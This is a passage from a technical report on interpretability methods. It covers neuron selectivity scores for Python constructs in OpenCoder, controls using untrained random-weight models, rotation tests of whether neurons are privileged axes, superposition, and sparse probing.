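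Wilam instead lists the factors that can vary around a Python construct, including names and values, nesting, length and the other constructs nearby. A program generates prompts in which each factor varies at the rate found in a reference collection of 253,398 Python files, and it records every choice. For each construct, Wilam then compares three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its proper role. For the "for" loop, this means code such as `for x in range(n):`.
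- Set B contains the same token in another role. The word "for" appears in a comment, a string or a variable name, or in a comprehension, a compact way to build a list, such as `[x * 2 for x in values]`.
- Set C is ordinary code, chosen without regard to the construct.

For each neuron, Wilam takes the average activation at the construct's first token on set A and subtracts the average on set B. This removes what the token contributes regardless of its role, and Wilam compares it to Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes. Wilam then divides the difference by the neuron's usual spread at that kind of position, measured on set C. There are 20 kinds of position, one for each combination of four token types and five equal segments of the prompt. The scores for all neurons form the construct's profile, and the 5% of neurons with the largest scores (7,373 in OpenCoder) are its selected neurons.

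This choice of unit affects which neurons the method selects. When Wilam used fewer kinds of position, the selected neurons overlapped with the original ones by a median of 73% to 87%, depending on the version. For 78 to 167 of the 169 constructs, this changed the selection more than drawing new prompts did.

To find out how much a profile depends on the particular prompts, Wilam generated everything twice. Each of these two batteries has 720 prompts per construct in set A and 720 in set B. For set A, they come from eight basic versions of the construct, each placed in 90 different surroundings. The distance between two profiles is

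d = √(2(1 − cos))

where cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the profiles have the same shape. The distance between the two batteries' profiles serves as a noise unit for judging other changes. The median similarity was 0.986, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. But the batteries reuse the same eight versions and vary only the surroundings, so they aren't fully independent. Wilam acknowledges that the noise unit is too small for this reason, and estimates margins of error by resampling the eight versions.

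Another remaining confound is the position of "for" within a statement. OpenCoder processes code from left to right, so its activations at "for" depend only on that word and the code before it. A loop's "for" begins a statement, while in set B the word usually appears in the middle of one, or inside a comment or string. A neuron that detects the start of a statement could therefore score highly for the loop. If such neurons dominated, statement constructs would share most of their selected neurons. Wilam grouped constructs by the neurons they share, and the groups didn't separate statements from expressions, so these neurons are unlikely to be the main part of the profiles.

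### What the nine checks found

Wilam then ran nine checks on the batteries and the model. The table gives their outcomes for the fully trained model.

| Check | Constructs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two batteries agree? | 188 | Median similarity of 0.986 |
| How many prompts are enough? | 31 | A median of 56 out of 720 gives a similarity of 0.99 to the full set |
| Does adding text change the scores? | 31 | A median of 2.4% of neurons are sensitive, but more than 5% for eight statements |
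| Does a different mix of surroundings change the profile? | 188 | Yes, by a median of 2.34 noise units |
| Are the margins of error wide enough? | 188 | Too narrow for 33 constructs |
| Do sets A and B have the same neighbouring constructs? | 8 | No, the largest gaps are 19 to 68 percentage points, against a limit of 15 |
| Does a profile remain after shuffling the A and B labels? | 31 | Real profiles are a median 10.7 times the null's 95th percentile |
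| Do two halves of the same set give a profile? | 31 | Real profiles are a median 12.8 times the null's 95th percentile |
| Does the minimum value for the spread matter? | 188 | Hardly, it moves profiles by at most 0.035 noise units |

The two comparisons with a null are pass-or-fail, and all 31 constructs passed both. The other checks limit what a researcher may claim. The factor of 10.7 is large, but a comparison with shuffled labels only rules out chance, so a profile caused entirely by neighbouring constructs could also pass.

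The check on surroundings is more informative about confounds. Because the program recorded every choice, Wilam could reweight the prompts and recalculate the profile for a different mix of code. The profile moved by more than one noise unit for all but 4 of the 188 constructs. The profiles kept most of their shape, with a median similarity to the original of about 0.91. But the change was more than twice what new prompts from the same mix would cause, so two careful studies of the same construct could disagree because they used different kinds of code.

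Wilam tried to match the constructs near the target in sets A and B, but the matching failed for all eight statements that can have such neighbours. For two of them, Wilam could estimate the effect of the mismatch by reweighting set B. The profile moved by 2.95 noise units for the "for" loop and 5.50 for the "with" statement. The selected neurons stayed largely the same for the loop, but only 77% remained for "with", compared with the 92% to 94% that two batteries share. Wilam kept the original profiles because the reweighted ones depended on only a fifth to a third of the prompts and were noisier.

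For other statements, reweighting was impossible. Only 69% of the set A prompts for "while" contained a comparison such as `x < 10`, but every set B prompt did, so set B had no prompts without one to give more weight. Better prompt generation could fix this, but some accompanying features are part of the construct itself. An "if" statement usually tests a comparison, so removing comparisons from set A would produce code that programmers rarely write.

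### The same token in two roles

The neurons selected for a token can depend heavily on the token's role. Wilam compared the neurons selected for the keyword "for" in a loop with those selected for it in a comprehension. The two sets overlapped by only 25% to 27%, compared with 5% for random selections and 87% for two batteries of the same loop. The sets for "if" as a statement and "if" within an expression also overlapped by about 27%. A study that pooled all uses of "for" would average over two largely different sets of neurons.

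The overlap is low partly because the subtraction has already removed much of the neurons' response to the token regardless of its role, so the overlap describes only the response that remains. The loop's set B also includes some comprehensions, which may reduce the overlap further.

The overlap is higher when the role stays the same and the token changes, but it is still well below the limit. The indented and unindented "for" share 49% of their selected neurons, while two batteries of the same token share about 84%. The selected neurons therefore depend on both the role and the token. Someone who studied only indented loops could not assume the same neurons respond to loops elsewhere.

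### A score belongs to a population of inputs

On this evidence, the claim "this neuron is selective for plurals" is incomplete unless it comes with a description of the nouns, the sentences around them, how often each kind of sentence occurs, the position where the activation was read and the inputs used for comparison. Reporting these details doesn't remove the confounds, but it lets other researchers see which ones remain and test whether a different mix of inputs changes the result. A probe's accuracy needs the same description, so a selectivity score has no advantage here just because it requires no training.

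Wilam's figures come from a single-author preprint on one small model and one programming language. He hasn't compared the generated prompts with real code or repeated the study on a second model. He reran four of the checks after finding an error in how his code matched activations to prompts, though the correction increased the margins over both nulls.

The design would be harder to apply to ordinary language. Python's grammar lists the possible roles of "for", and a parser can determine exactly which one it has in a program. For grammatical number, set B is hard to build because "keys" is plural almost wherever it occurs. One could mention the word instead of using it, as in "The word keys is short", where the verb is singular. But such sentences are rare, so a neuron that separates them from ordinary plurals may only be responding to how unusual they are.

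## Comparing the trained model with an untrained one

A neuron can respond reliably to plural nouns on carefully matched inputs even without training, because networks with random weights also contain such neurons. To measure what training contributed, a researcher runs the same inputs through an untrained reference, a network with the same architecture but random weights, and scores its neurons in the same way.

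### Why random weights produce selective neurons

A neuron with random weights mixes its inputs in random proportions, so two different inputs almost always produce different activations. If the neuron's inputs differ on average between singular and plural nouns, its average activation will usually differ too. This difference in activation is small for most neurons, but among thousands of them, a few will happen to have weights that make it large.

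Suppose each noun reaches a layer as a list of n numbers, with independent noise of equal size in each. The average plural list and the average singular list are a distance D apart, measured in standard deviations of that noise. Leaving aside the neuron's nonlinear function, the standardised differences of random neurons then roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of

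D / √n

In OpenCoder-1.5B, n is 2,240. If D is 10, a linear probe could classify almost every noun correctly. The standard deviation would then be 0.21, so the best of the 6,144 neurons in a layer would have a standardised difference of about 0.8. A cut-off on that neuron would classify about 66% of the nouns correctly.

This score would pass every test for chance. It doesn't shrink when the researcher adds nouns, it persists on held-out inputs, and it exceeds the scores from shuffled labels. No probe produced it. The neuron does respond differently to the two sets, but training didn't cause the difference.

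In an untrained language model, the initial word vectors are usually random, so "keys" is no more similar to "dogs" than to "dog". The averages of ten plural and ten singular nouns will still differ by accident, and every sentence containing those nouns will reproduce the difference. Testing on new nouns removes this accidental difference. But new nouns don't help if the plural sentences also contain "these" or "several" before the position where the researcher reads the activation. Attention carries information from earlier words forward even when its weights are random, so a random neuron can respond to "these" whichever noun follows.

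### Faces and dots in untrained vision networks

Baek, Song and colleagues looked for face-selective units in 100 randomly initialised versions of AlexNet, an image classifier (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021). They used greyscale images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object, controlling for brightness, contrast, size and location. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded significantly more to faces (p < 0.001, uncorrected). At that threshold, chance alone would produce about 22 units that favour faces.

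The selected units also responded more to faces than to objects in four sets of new face images, and they didn't respond more to scrambled faces than to objects. Their average selectivity was comparable to that of face neurons in monkeys. Baek and colleagues take these results as a sign that brains could have some face selectivity before any visual experience. For someone studying a trained network, the results mean that a neuron can look convincingly selective without any training.

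The share of face-selective units in the untrained network also rose with depth, from 0.008% in the first convolutional layer to 0.58% in the fifth. Architecture can therefore produce some of the shape of a curve of selectivity against depth, such as the workshop paper's curves for Qwen3. Plotting the same curve for an untrained network would show how much.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, used an untrained network to challenge a claim about counting. Nasr and colleagues had earlier shown images of 1 to 30 dots to a network trained to recognise objects. They found that 9.6% of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer were selective for the number of dots, with response curves like those of neurons in monkeys. When Zhang and Wu gave the same images to a network with random weights, 12.8% of units met the same criterion, and their response curves looked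 similar.

Nasr and colleagues had used only seven images for each combination of number and image style. With 20 images, the share of selective units in the object-trained network fell to about 2%, and with 80 it reached zero. The share in the untrained network also fell rapidly. But in a network trained to count the dots, 68.4% of units were selective, and about 60% were still selective with 100 images per combination.

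Zhang and Wu blame the small number of images, but this can't be the whole explanation. A unit counted as selective only if its response depended on the number of dots at p < 0.01. If the test works properly, about 1% of units that don't respond to number will pass it by chance, however few images there are, and 12.8% is far more than that. The response also had to show no significant dependence on image style, alone or in combination with number. With more images, even a slight dependence on style becomes significant and disqualifies the unit. Many of the units were therefore probably responding to something that varies with number in only some styles, such as the total area of the dots, and the test used too few images to detect this.

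### OpenCoder with random weights

Wilam ran both batteries of Python prompts on the trained checkpoints and on two untrained versions of OpenCoder with different random seeds.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two batteries' profiles (cosine) | 0.710 and 0.717 | 0.981 to 0.989 |
| Raw size of the profile | 6.34 and 6.13 | 48.7 to 68.8 |
| Overlap between the neurons each battery selects | 0.28 | 0.84 at the first checkpoint |

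The trained model's response is about eight to eleven times as large as the untrained model's and much more repeatable. But the untrained figures are also well above chance, which would be a cosine near 0 for two unrelated profiles and an overlap of 0.05 for two random selections of neurons. A researcher who compared the results only with chance could correctly report that OpenCoder with random weights contains repeatable neurons for Python constructs.

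These neurons can't be responding mainly to the construct's own token, because Wilam's contrast uses the same token in nearly all prompts. Most of the signal must come from the code before that token. A "for" inside a comment follows a comment marker and ordinary words, while a loop's "for" follows a complete statement, and attention with random weights carries some of that difference forward. Both batteries also use the same eight basic versions of each construct, which makes their results more alike.

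Probes trained on the same contrast should also be compared with an untrained model. In the untrained model, linear probes on the running state at the construct's token reached a median accuracy of 0.653, where guessing would give 0.5. By the first trained checkpoint, that median was 0.998. Probes on the untrained model's MLP neurons reached a median of 0.802. This figure may be higher because each layer turns 2,240 numbers into 6,144 through a nonlinear function, which gives a linear probe more combinations to work with. But Wilam tested the MLP neurons on 31 constructs and the running state on 164, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

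The probes also distinguished a "for" loop from a "for" in a comprehension, with an accuracy of 0.68 to 0.75 in the untrained model and 0.999 in the trained one. Without an untrained model for comparison, researchers could mistake an accuracy of 0.75 for a modest discovery. The comparison is just as necessary for a fixed score, which can also pick up information that random weights preserve.

### Neurons for Tamil script

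*Agaram 2.5B* counts a neuron as selective if at least 16 of its 20 strongest activations fall in Tamil-script passages. By this rule, 2.5% of neurons were selective in a version of the smallest Gemma 4 model with random weights. Tamil script makes up 54% of the tokens Gemma receives from the test passages, so a neuron whose 20 strongest activations fell on tokens at random would have a 1.5% chance of reaching 16. The remaining percentage point presumably comes from random neurons that respond to common Tamil tokens.

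The fair comparison for the untrained Gemma model is its trained version, which reached 14%. The Tamil model's 44% comes from a different architecture and tokeniser, for which the report has no random-weight count. Tamil script is only 45% of that model's tokens, so chance alone would give about 0.15%, and its untrained baseline might be lower than Gemma's. The gap between 44% and 14% doesn't isolate the effect of training mostly on Tamil either, because, as *Agaram 2.5B* acknowledges, the models also differ in architecture, tokeniser and training data.

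The random-weight control did prevent one misleading result. The researchers had defined a class of "mixed" neurons that respond to both Tamil script and Tamil written in Latin letters. These neurons might have suggested that the model connects the two ways of writing, but they were as common with random weights as in the trained models, so the researchers dropped the class.

They also tested whether a Tamil sentence's average activations were closest to those of its English translation, among 997 candidates. With random weights, the correct translation was closest 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Names and numbers that appear in both versions could explain why this is above chance. Trained models succeeded at least 98.6% of the time, so the comparison with random weights leaves little doubt that training mattered here.

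### What random language models preserve

A transformer with random weights mainly preserves which words it received, and interpretability measures can give it high scores for that. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active "latents" in a very large set. Researchers use latents instead of neurons, hoping that each one stands for a single concept.

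Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of what activated each latent, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated it. In the largest models, the explanations worked about as well for randomised models as for trained ones. The difference between the two was larger in the smaller models.

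In a further control, the trained model received a new random vector every time a word appeared, so "key" had a different vector from one sentence to the next. The explanations then did little better than guessing. The success of the random models therefore depends on each word having a consistent vector.

The latents did differ in how many words they responded to. At every depth in the random models, a typical latent responded to one or a few words, such as "trainers" or "tasks". In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these latents still had a clear explanation. One responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic growth.

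An autoencoder requires training, so these results don't apply directly to selectivity scores. But the measure that separated trained from random models is easy to use on neurons. For each neuron that seems selective for plurals, a researcher can calculate how its activation is distributed across nouns. If "keys" and "dogs" account for most of it, the neuron may only be detecting those particular words, as a neuron with random weights could. If the activation is spread over hundreds of plurals, including ones the researcher didn't use to select the neuron, random weights are a much less likely explanation.

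### Choosing the untrained reference

"Untrained" can mean several things, and the choice affects the comparison. The simplest option is the model before its first training step, which the Pythia developers have released. It is also the best option for following individual neurons, because neuron 500 is the same unit at the start and end of a run. If the untrained model is initialized with a new random seed instead, its neuron numbers don't correspond to the trained model's, so only totals and distributions can be compared.

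The starting weights can have a very different scale from the trained ones. Heap and colleagues therefore also replaced each of the trained model's weight matrices with random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. On several measures, the resulting models resembled the trained model more than the model with its original starting weights did. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, instead randomly shuffled the weights. Shuffling a trained network's weights keeps their exact values, including any extreme ones that a normal distribution would miss.

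The scale of the weights matters more for some networks and scores than for others. Baek and colleagues varied the spread of AlexNet's random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value, and neither the number of face units nor their selectivity changed much. This makes sense for a simple feedforward network, where multiplying every weight in a layer by ten mostly multiplies the activations by ten. In a transformer, larger weights also sharpen attention and change how much each layer adds to the running state. A raw gap between trained and untrained models may therefore partly reflect larger weights, a problem that standardised and rank-based scores mostly avoid.

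Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the trained word vectors in the untrained model. If they randomise everything, the gap between the two models measures the effect of all training, whereas keeping the word vectors measures only what the trained layers add. Trained word vectors already contain a lot of grammatical information, as Voita and Titov's probes on ELMo's vectors showed. Random layers on top of them may therefore contain neurons that respond to plural nouns in general, including new ones. To support a claim that the trained layers compute grammatical number, the trained model has to beat this baseline, which is harder than beating a fully random model. Heap and colleagues tested both versions.

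One random network isn't enough to show how much the result varies. The 250 face units in AlexNet were an average over 100 networks, with a standard deviation of 63, so about one network in twenty would have fewer than 125 or more than 375. Wilam's two seeds gave very similar results, but those results summarize many constructs and neurons, and a result for a single construct or layer could vary much more. A trained model that scores higher than all of 19 untrained networks has a p-value of 1/20, by the same reasoning as for shuffled labels. The untrained networks require no computation beyond running the inputs. Saving their random weights also helps. Wilam kept the measurements but can't recreate the two untrained models, because the same seed gives different weights in different versions of the software.

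Localizers that keep the top 1% of units, such as the one AlKhamissi and colleagues use, will find the same number of "language units" in a trained model and an untrained one, so that number can't show a gap. The useful comparison is between the selected units' scores, or between their responses to new inputs. Measuring the overlap between split halves in an untrained model could also expose responses to particular words, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues couldn't rule out with their arbitrary-label control. If an untrained Gemma also produced a high overlap for some phenomenon, the wording of the sentences would be the likely cause.

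### Following selectivity through training

Checkpoints saved during training show when the gap appears and whether it keeps growing. Wilam gives these figures for the "for" loop. Concentration is the share of the total squared standardised score from the top 5% of neurons.

| | Untrained | 4.2 billion tokens | 83.9 billion | 2,034 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw size | 15.7 | 184.5 | 143.0 | 96.0 |
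| Standardised size | 30.2 | 239.6 | 270.9 | 251.5 |
| Concentration | 0.390 | 0.471 | 0.538 | 0.505 |
| Agreement between batteries | 0.427 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Overlap of selected neurons | 0.293 | 0.902 | 0.889 | 0.872 |

The gap between the trained and untrained models depends on the measure. The final standardised size is about eight times the untrained one, but concentration only rises from 0.39 to about 0.5. If the scores followed a bell curve, the top 5% of neurons would account for 0.28. A study of the trained model alone might report that a small group of neurons carries half of the response to loops, but it would not show that a similar group carries 39% of a much smaller response before training. Wilam therefore calls a construct concentrated only if it clearly exceeds the untrained reference in both concentration and agreement between batteries.

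Most of the gap is already present at the first trained checkpoint, after 1,000 steps, so these checkpoints can't show whether selectivity for the loop appeared gradually or suddenly. Dating its appearance would require much earlier checkpoints.

The profile also keeps changing after the two batteries agree almost perfectly. The median construct's profile moved by 8.56 noise units over 1,000 steps early in training, and by 3.56 over the same number of steps later. Both figures are well above one unit, so these are real changes in the model. A list of selective neurons from one checkpoint may therefore be wrong for the next.

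The clearest sign that training builds something more abstract than a response to a word comes from the twelve constructs with two tokens, such as the indented and unindented "for". At the end of training, the two tokens of a construct share between 44% and 71% of their selected neurons. For all twelve, this overlap was lower at the first checkpoint. Larger weights could explain stronger responses more easily than they could explain why the responses to the two tokens became more alike.

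### What a gap over the untrained reference shows

If the trained model scores well above a suitable set of untrained models on the same inputs, training produced the difference. This establishes claim (c) from the start of the report, but leaves open (b), whether the neurons respond to the concept or to something that varies with it.

Comparison with an untrained model exposes some confounds but not others. Random neurons can respond to a word that appears in only one set of sentences, and often to a difference in length, so these confounds tend to raise the untrained model's score too. But an untrained model can't usefully predict the next word, so a neuron that tracks surprisal can only develop through training. Such a neuron will produce a large gap between the trained and untrained scores even if it has nothing to do with grammar. Training could also make neurons respond more strongly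 to every difference between inputs. To check this, a researcher can measure the gap for an arbitrary contrast, such as nouns from the first and second halves of the alphabet, and see whether the gap for grammatical number is larger.

A network trained on another task can be a better reference, because it has learned from data but its task did not require the concept. In the counting dispute, for example, the object-recognition network had slightly fewer number-selective units than the random network by Nasr and colleagues' criterion, while the network trained to count had several times as many. The same control is difficult for grammatical number. English marks it on nouns, verbs, pronouns and some determiners, so learning it helps a language model predict almost any ordinary text. A small model trained on an artificial language without agreement would be more practical, though its results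 might not carry over to a large model.

Subtracting the untrained score also doesn't identify the neurons that training changed. The neurons that respond to Tamil script in a random Gemma model, for example, needn't be among those that do so after training. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) reports a similar mismatch in how well language models predict people's brain activity. The brain regions that three untrained models predicted best had a 79% overlap across the models, but only an 18% overlap with the regions where training improved the predictions most. Ranking neurons by final score can therefore give a different order from ranking them by how much training added. A researcher who has the model's own starting weights can calculate both the final score and the change for every neuron.

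Similar scores for trained and untrained models are also hard to interpret. Heap and colleagues found similar explanation scores for trained and random-weight Pythia models, but the range of words that activated each latent differed. They don't conclude that the trained models had learned nothing beyond what random weights provide. When a selectivity score fails to separate trained from untrained neurons, the concept may be missing from the trained model, or the contrast may be so easy that neurons with random weights can also detect it. Testing a harder contrast, with new nouns and no other cue to grammatical number, would help distinguish these explanations.

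## Testing whether single neurons are the right unit

Claim (d) is that single neurons encode number, and it can be false even when a trained model scores higher than every untrained reference. Scoring each neuron separately assumes that the network's own coordinates matter. A researcher can test this assumption by replacing those coordinates with random ones and checking whether the scores fall.

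### Rotating the axes

A layer with 400 neurons represents each input as 400 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A random rotation points the axes in new directions and leaves the distances between points unchanged. Each new axis is a random weighted mix of all the neurons, and a researcher can score it as if it were a neuron.

Rotation makes no difference to what a linear probe can achieve. If r is the list of activations, w the probe's weights and Q the rotation, then

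(Qw) · (Qr) = w · r

so rotating the weights along with the activations gives the same predictions. (A lasso penalty breaks this equivalence in training, because it favours weights of zero on individual axes.) A probe's accuracy therefore can't show whether number lies along one neuron's axis or somewhere between the axes, but neuron scores can.

Suppose neuron A, with its standardised difference of 5, is the only one of the 400 that carries number, and all 400 have independent noise of the same size. A cut-off on A classifies 99.4% of nouns correctly. A random rotation spreads the difference over all the axes. A typical axis then has a standardised difference of about 5/√400 = 0.25, and the best has about 0.8, which is enough to classify 65% of nouns correctly. A linear probe still gets 99.4%. If the model had stored number in a random direction, its neurons would have scored no better than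 the rotated axes. So if more neurons than rotated axes are selective, that is evidence that the neurons themselves matter.

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau and colleagues ran this test on an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They matched each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer to labelled parts of images, then counted the visual concepts that had at least one matching unit. A random rotation reduced the count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. This was surprising because earlier work had found no difference between single units and random combinations of them. An extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in two more AlexNets. The count can exaggerate the change, because a unit that falls just below the threshold no longer counts as a match at all.

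Bau and colleagues also found that a network does not need many such units to be accurate. A version of AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had far fewer matching units than the original but was about as accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for training to rotate the axes.

### Why the nonlinearity matters

In a transformer, whether to expect an excess depends on which neurons the study uses. The dimensions of a layer's output belong to the residual stream, the running state that all layers read from and add to through weight matrices. Rotating the residual stream and all these matrices to match, with small adjustments to the normalisation steps, would leave the model's predictions the same, so the architecture gives no dimension a special role.

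MLP units are different because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the function doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the axes of an MLP aren't interchangeable with rotated ones. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

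In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) expect MLP neurons to be more likely to have separate meanings because MLP activations have a privileged basis. They see no reason to expect the same of the residual stream, except for possible quirks of the training algorithm. But a privileged basis only makes it more likely that a concept lines up with a neuron, so we still have to measure whether number does so in a particular model.

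### Rotation tests in language models

The broadest test so far is on the residual stream, where one would expect the model's own axes to have no special role. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. For each contrast, they found the axis that correlated best with the label on one set of inputs and measured its correlation on another. They did this for the model's own axes, for ten random rotations, and for a rotation trained to match the label as well as possible. The contrasts included 12 of BLiMP's phenomena, correct and incorrect endings on invented words, and category words, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" against "caterpillars, and other gems". They also used people's ratings of words.

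| Contrast | Advantage of the model's own axes over random ones | Correlation after the trained rotation |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 0.018 | 0.78 |
| Endings on invented words | 0.038 | 0.68 |
| Category words | 0.046 | 0.59 |
| Ratings of perceptual qualities | 0.054 | 0.60 |
| Ratings of emotional qualities | 0.032 | 0.60 |

The advantage is small but consistent. The model's own axes did better than random ones in all 12 models on BLiMP, and in at least 9 of 12 on every other contrast. Within BLiMP, the advantage tended to be larger for irregular forms and agreement than for phenomena that depend only on sentence structure, which is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for grammatical number.

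The trained rotation did much better than the model's own axes in every model. For a yes-or-no label, training a rotation amounts to training a linear probe, because only one of the new axes has to match the label. Most of what a probe can find about these contrasts therefore isn't available from any one of the model's own axes. De Varda and colleagues call these axes "partially canonical".

Training seems to produce most of this small advantage. Before training, Pythia models with different random seeds matched each other about as well on random axes as on their own axes, with a difference in correlation of 0.003. By the end of training, the difference was 0.014. One possible cause is the Adam optimiser, which scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes. Residual dimensions may then inherit some of their behaviour from the MLP units that write to them.

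This matters for the overlap that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found between split halves, because their units are also dimensions of a layer's output. A rotated axis that responds to a contrast on one half should also respond to it on the other, so rotated axes might well show a similar overlap. The overlap shows that the response is reliable, but it doesn't show that the model's own dimensions are the right units for measuring it.

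In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same MLP neurons reappear when a model is retrained from a different seed. For each neuron in a GPT-2 model, they found the neuron in each of four other models whose activations correlated most strongly with it over 100 million tokens. They repeated the search on randomly rotated layers and subtracted the correlations they found there. The remaining correlation was above 0.5 for 1,253 of 98,304 neurons. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation, such as responding when the previous token contains a comma. The researchers acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is arbitrary, and a neuron could represent a concept in one model without having a counterpart in another. Still, only about one neuron in eighty passed, even though all five models shared an architecture and training data, which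 should have made matches more likely.

Two other papers give more reason to doubt the residual stream's axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds and concludes that their residual streams differ by a uniformly random rotation. Its evidence includes the angles of the fitted rotation's eigenvalues and the distance between that rotation and no rotation, which should be about 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But randomly renumbering the neurons would give nearly the same angles and a distance of about 31.97, so these two measures can't rule out that both models have the same neurons under different numbers. De Varda and colleagues allow for renumbering by matching each axis to its best partner, and even then the advantage is small enough that a nearly random rotation remains plausible.

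*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers drew a random basis before training and prescribed it for a transformer's concepts. The model adopted the basis without any loss of quality, and this result held across 25 runs with 13 different rotations. A transformer's concepts evidently don't have to lie on particular axes, but the experiment doesn't show where they lie in a model trained normally.

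Two artefacts can distort a rotation test. First, a few very large activations can make the model's own axes look falsely better, because rotation mixes these activations into every new axis, where they obscure the concept. De Varda and colleagues found that the first token, and often a final punctuation mark, inflated their results this way, so they excluded these tokens. Standardising every neuron before the rotation also helps. Second, some scores, such as LAPE and the class selectivity index, depend on where zero lies. Zero is meaningful for many MLP neurons but not for a random mix of them, so rotation can change these scores even if the neurons aren't aligned with the concept. The standardised difference and the ROC area avoid this problem.

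### A concept can be present when every neuron scores low

Suppose each of 400 neurons has a standardised difference of only 0.1 between plural and singular nouns, with independent noise. Each neuron then has an ROC area of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Summing their activations multiplies the difference between the plural and singular averages by 400 but the noise by only √400 = 20, so the sum has a standardised difference of 2 and an ROC area of 0.92.

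A search for selective neurons would probably miss this completely. With 500 nouns per class, a neuron with a difference of 0.1 has an average t of about 1.6, well below the 5.1 that the Bonferroni correction requires across OpenCoder's neurons. Even with 5,200 nouns per class, the average t would just reach 5.1, so about half of the 400 neurons would pass, and each of those carries almost no information about number.

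The next table compares this layer with the earlier one, where only neuron A encoded number. The figures are true ROC areas, without sampling error.

| | Best single neuron | Best of 400 rotated axes | All neurons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in neuron A only | 0.9998 | 0.71 | 0.9998 |
| Number spread evenly over 400 neurons | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.92 |

In the second layer, the best rotated axis scores higher than any single neuron because a few random mixes happen to add up many of the small differences. A probe would find number in both layers, and only the comparison with rotated axes would show that the two layers store it differently.

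The gain from pooling depends heavily on the neurons having independent noise. If every pair of neurons had a noise correlation of just 0.05, the ROC area of the sum would fall from 0.92 to 0.62, and no other linear combination would do better. Low scores on many neurons therefore don't show that a concept is present either. To claim that a layer doesn't represent number, a researcher needs to test the neurons together, which normally means training a probe.

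### Superposition and sparse probes

A model may spread concepts over several neurons because it has too few neurons to give each concept its own. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A readout can detect the first concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in (1, 0) and adding the results. This gives 1 if only the first concept is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is, so a threshold of zero works as long as the concepts occur one at a time. If all three occur together, they cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore suits rare concepts, which seldom occur together. Grammatical number comes up with almost every noun, so a model benefits more from giving it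 neurons of its own.

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A polysemantic neuron can still get a perfect score for number if none of its other triggers appear in the study's sentences, so a high score doesn't show that the neuron responds only to number. The model may also represent number even when neuron scores are low.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues measured how widely concepts are spread across neurons by limiting how many neurons a probe could use. They trained these sparse probes on MLP neurons in seven Pythia models, for over 100 properties of text. For each property, they shortlisted the neurons whose average activation differed most between text with and without it, which is the Probeless score. They then searched for the best set of k neurons and trained a classifier on it. With k = 1, the probe is little more than a selectivity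 score with a cut-off.

For some properties, the probes needed only one neuron. The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broad features of the context, such as whether the text is Python code. In the early layers, many properties required several neurons. The phrase "social security" corresponded to a combination of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Larger models used fewer neurons per property on average, but the effect varied by property. Some properties gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, others split into finer properties, and many didn't change.

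They also advise looking at a neuron's false positives and misses separately. If it responds to nearly all French text but also to much else, it may be polysemantic or represent something broader than French. If it responds only to French but misses much of it, it may represent something narrower, such as French nouns. They don't claim to have proved that any neuron has a single meaning, since that would require ruling out every other possible trigger.

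A sparse probe on a fixed set of neurons has too little capacity to memorise, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues argue, but the search for that set can have enough. A layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 34 million pairs and 300 quadrillion sets of five. As the sets get larger, the search therefore needs the same protection against chance results as a search over single neurons.

### Neurons or learned directions?

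Researchers still disagree about which unit to use. The strongest recent evidence for neurons comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They looked for the smallest part of Llama 3.1 8B that could choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" when everything outside that part was fixed at its average activation. About 200 MLP neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. They needed about as many sparse autoencoder latents, the learned features that also gave good explanation scores on random networks. With an older selection method, they needed about 100 times as many dimensions of the MLP's output as neurons. One would expect this if the nonlinearity gives neurons their meaning, because a further weight matrix separates the output from the nonlinearity.

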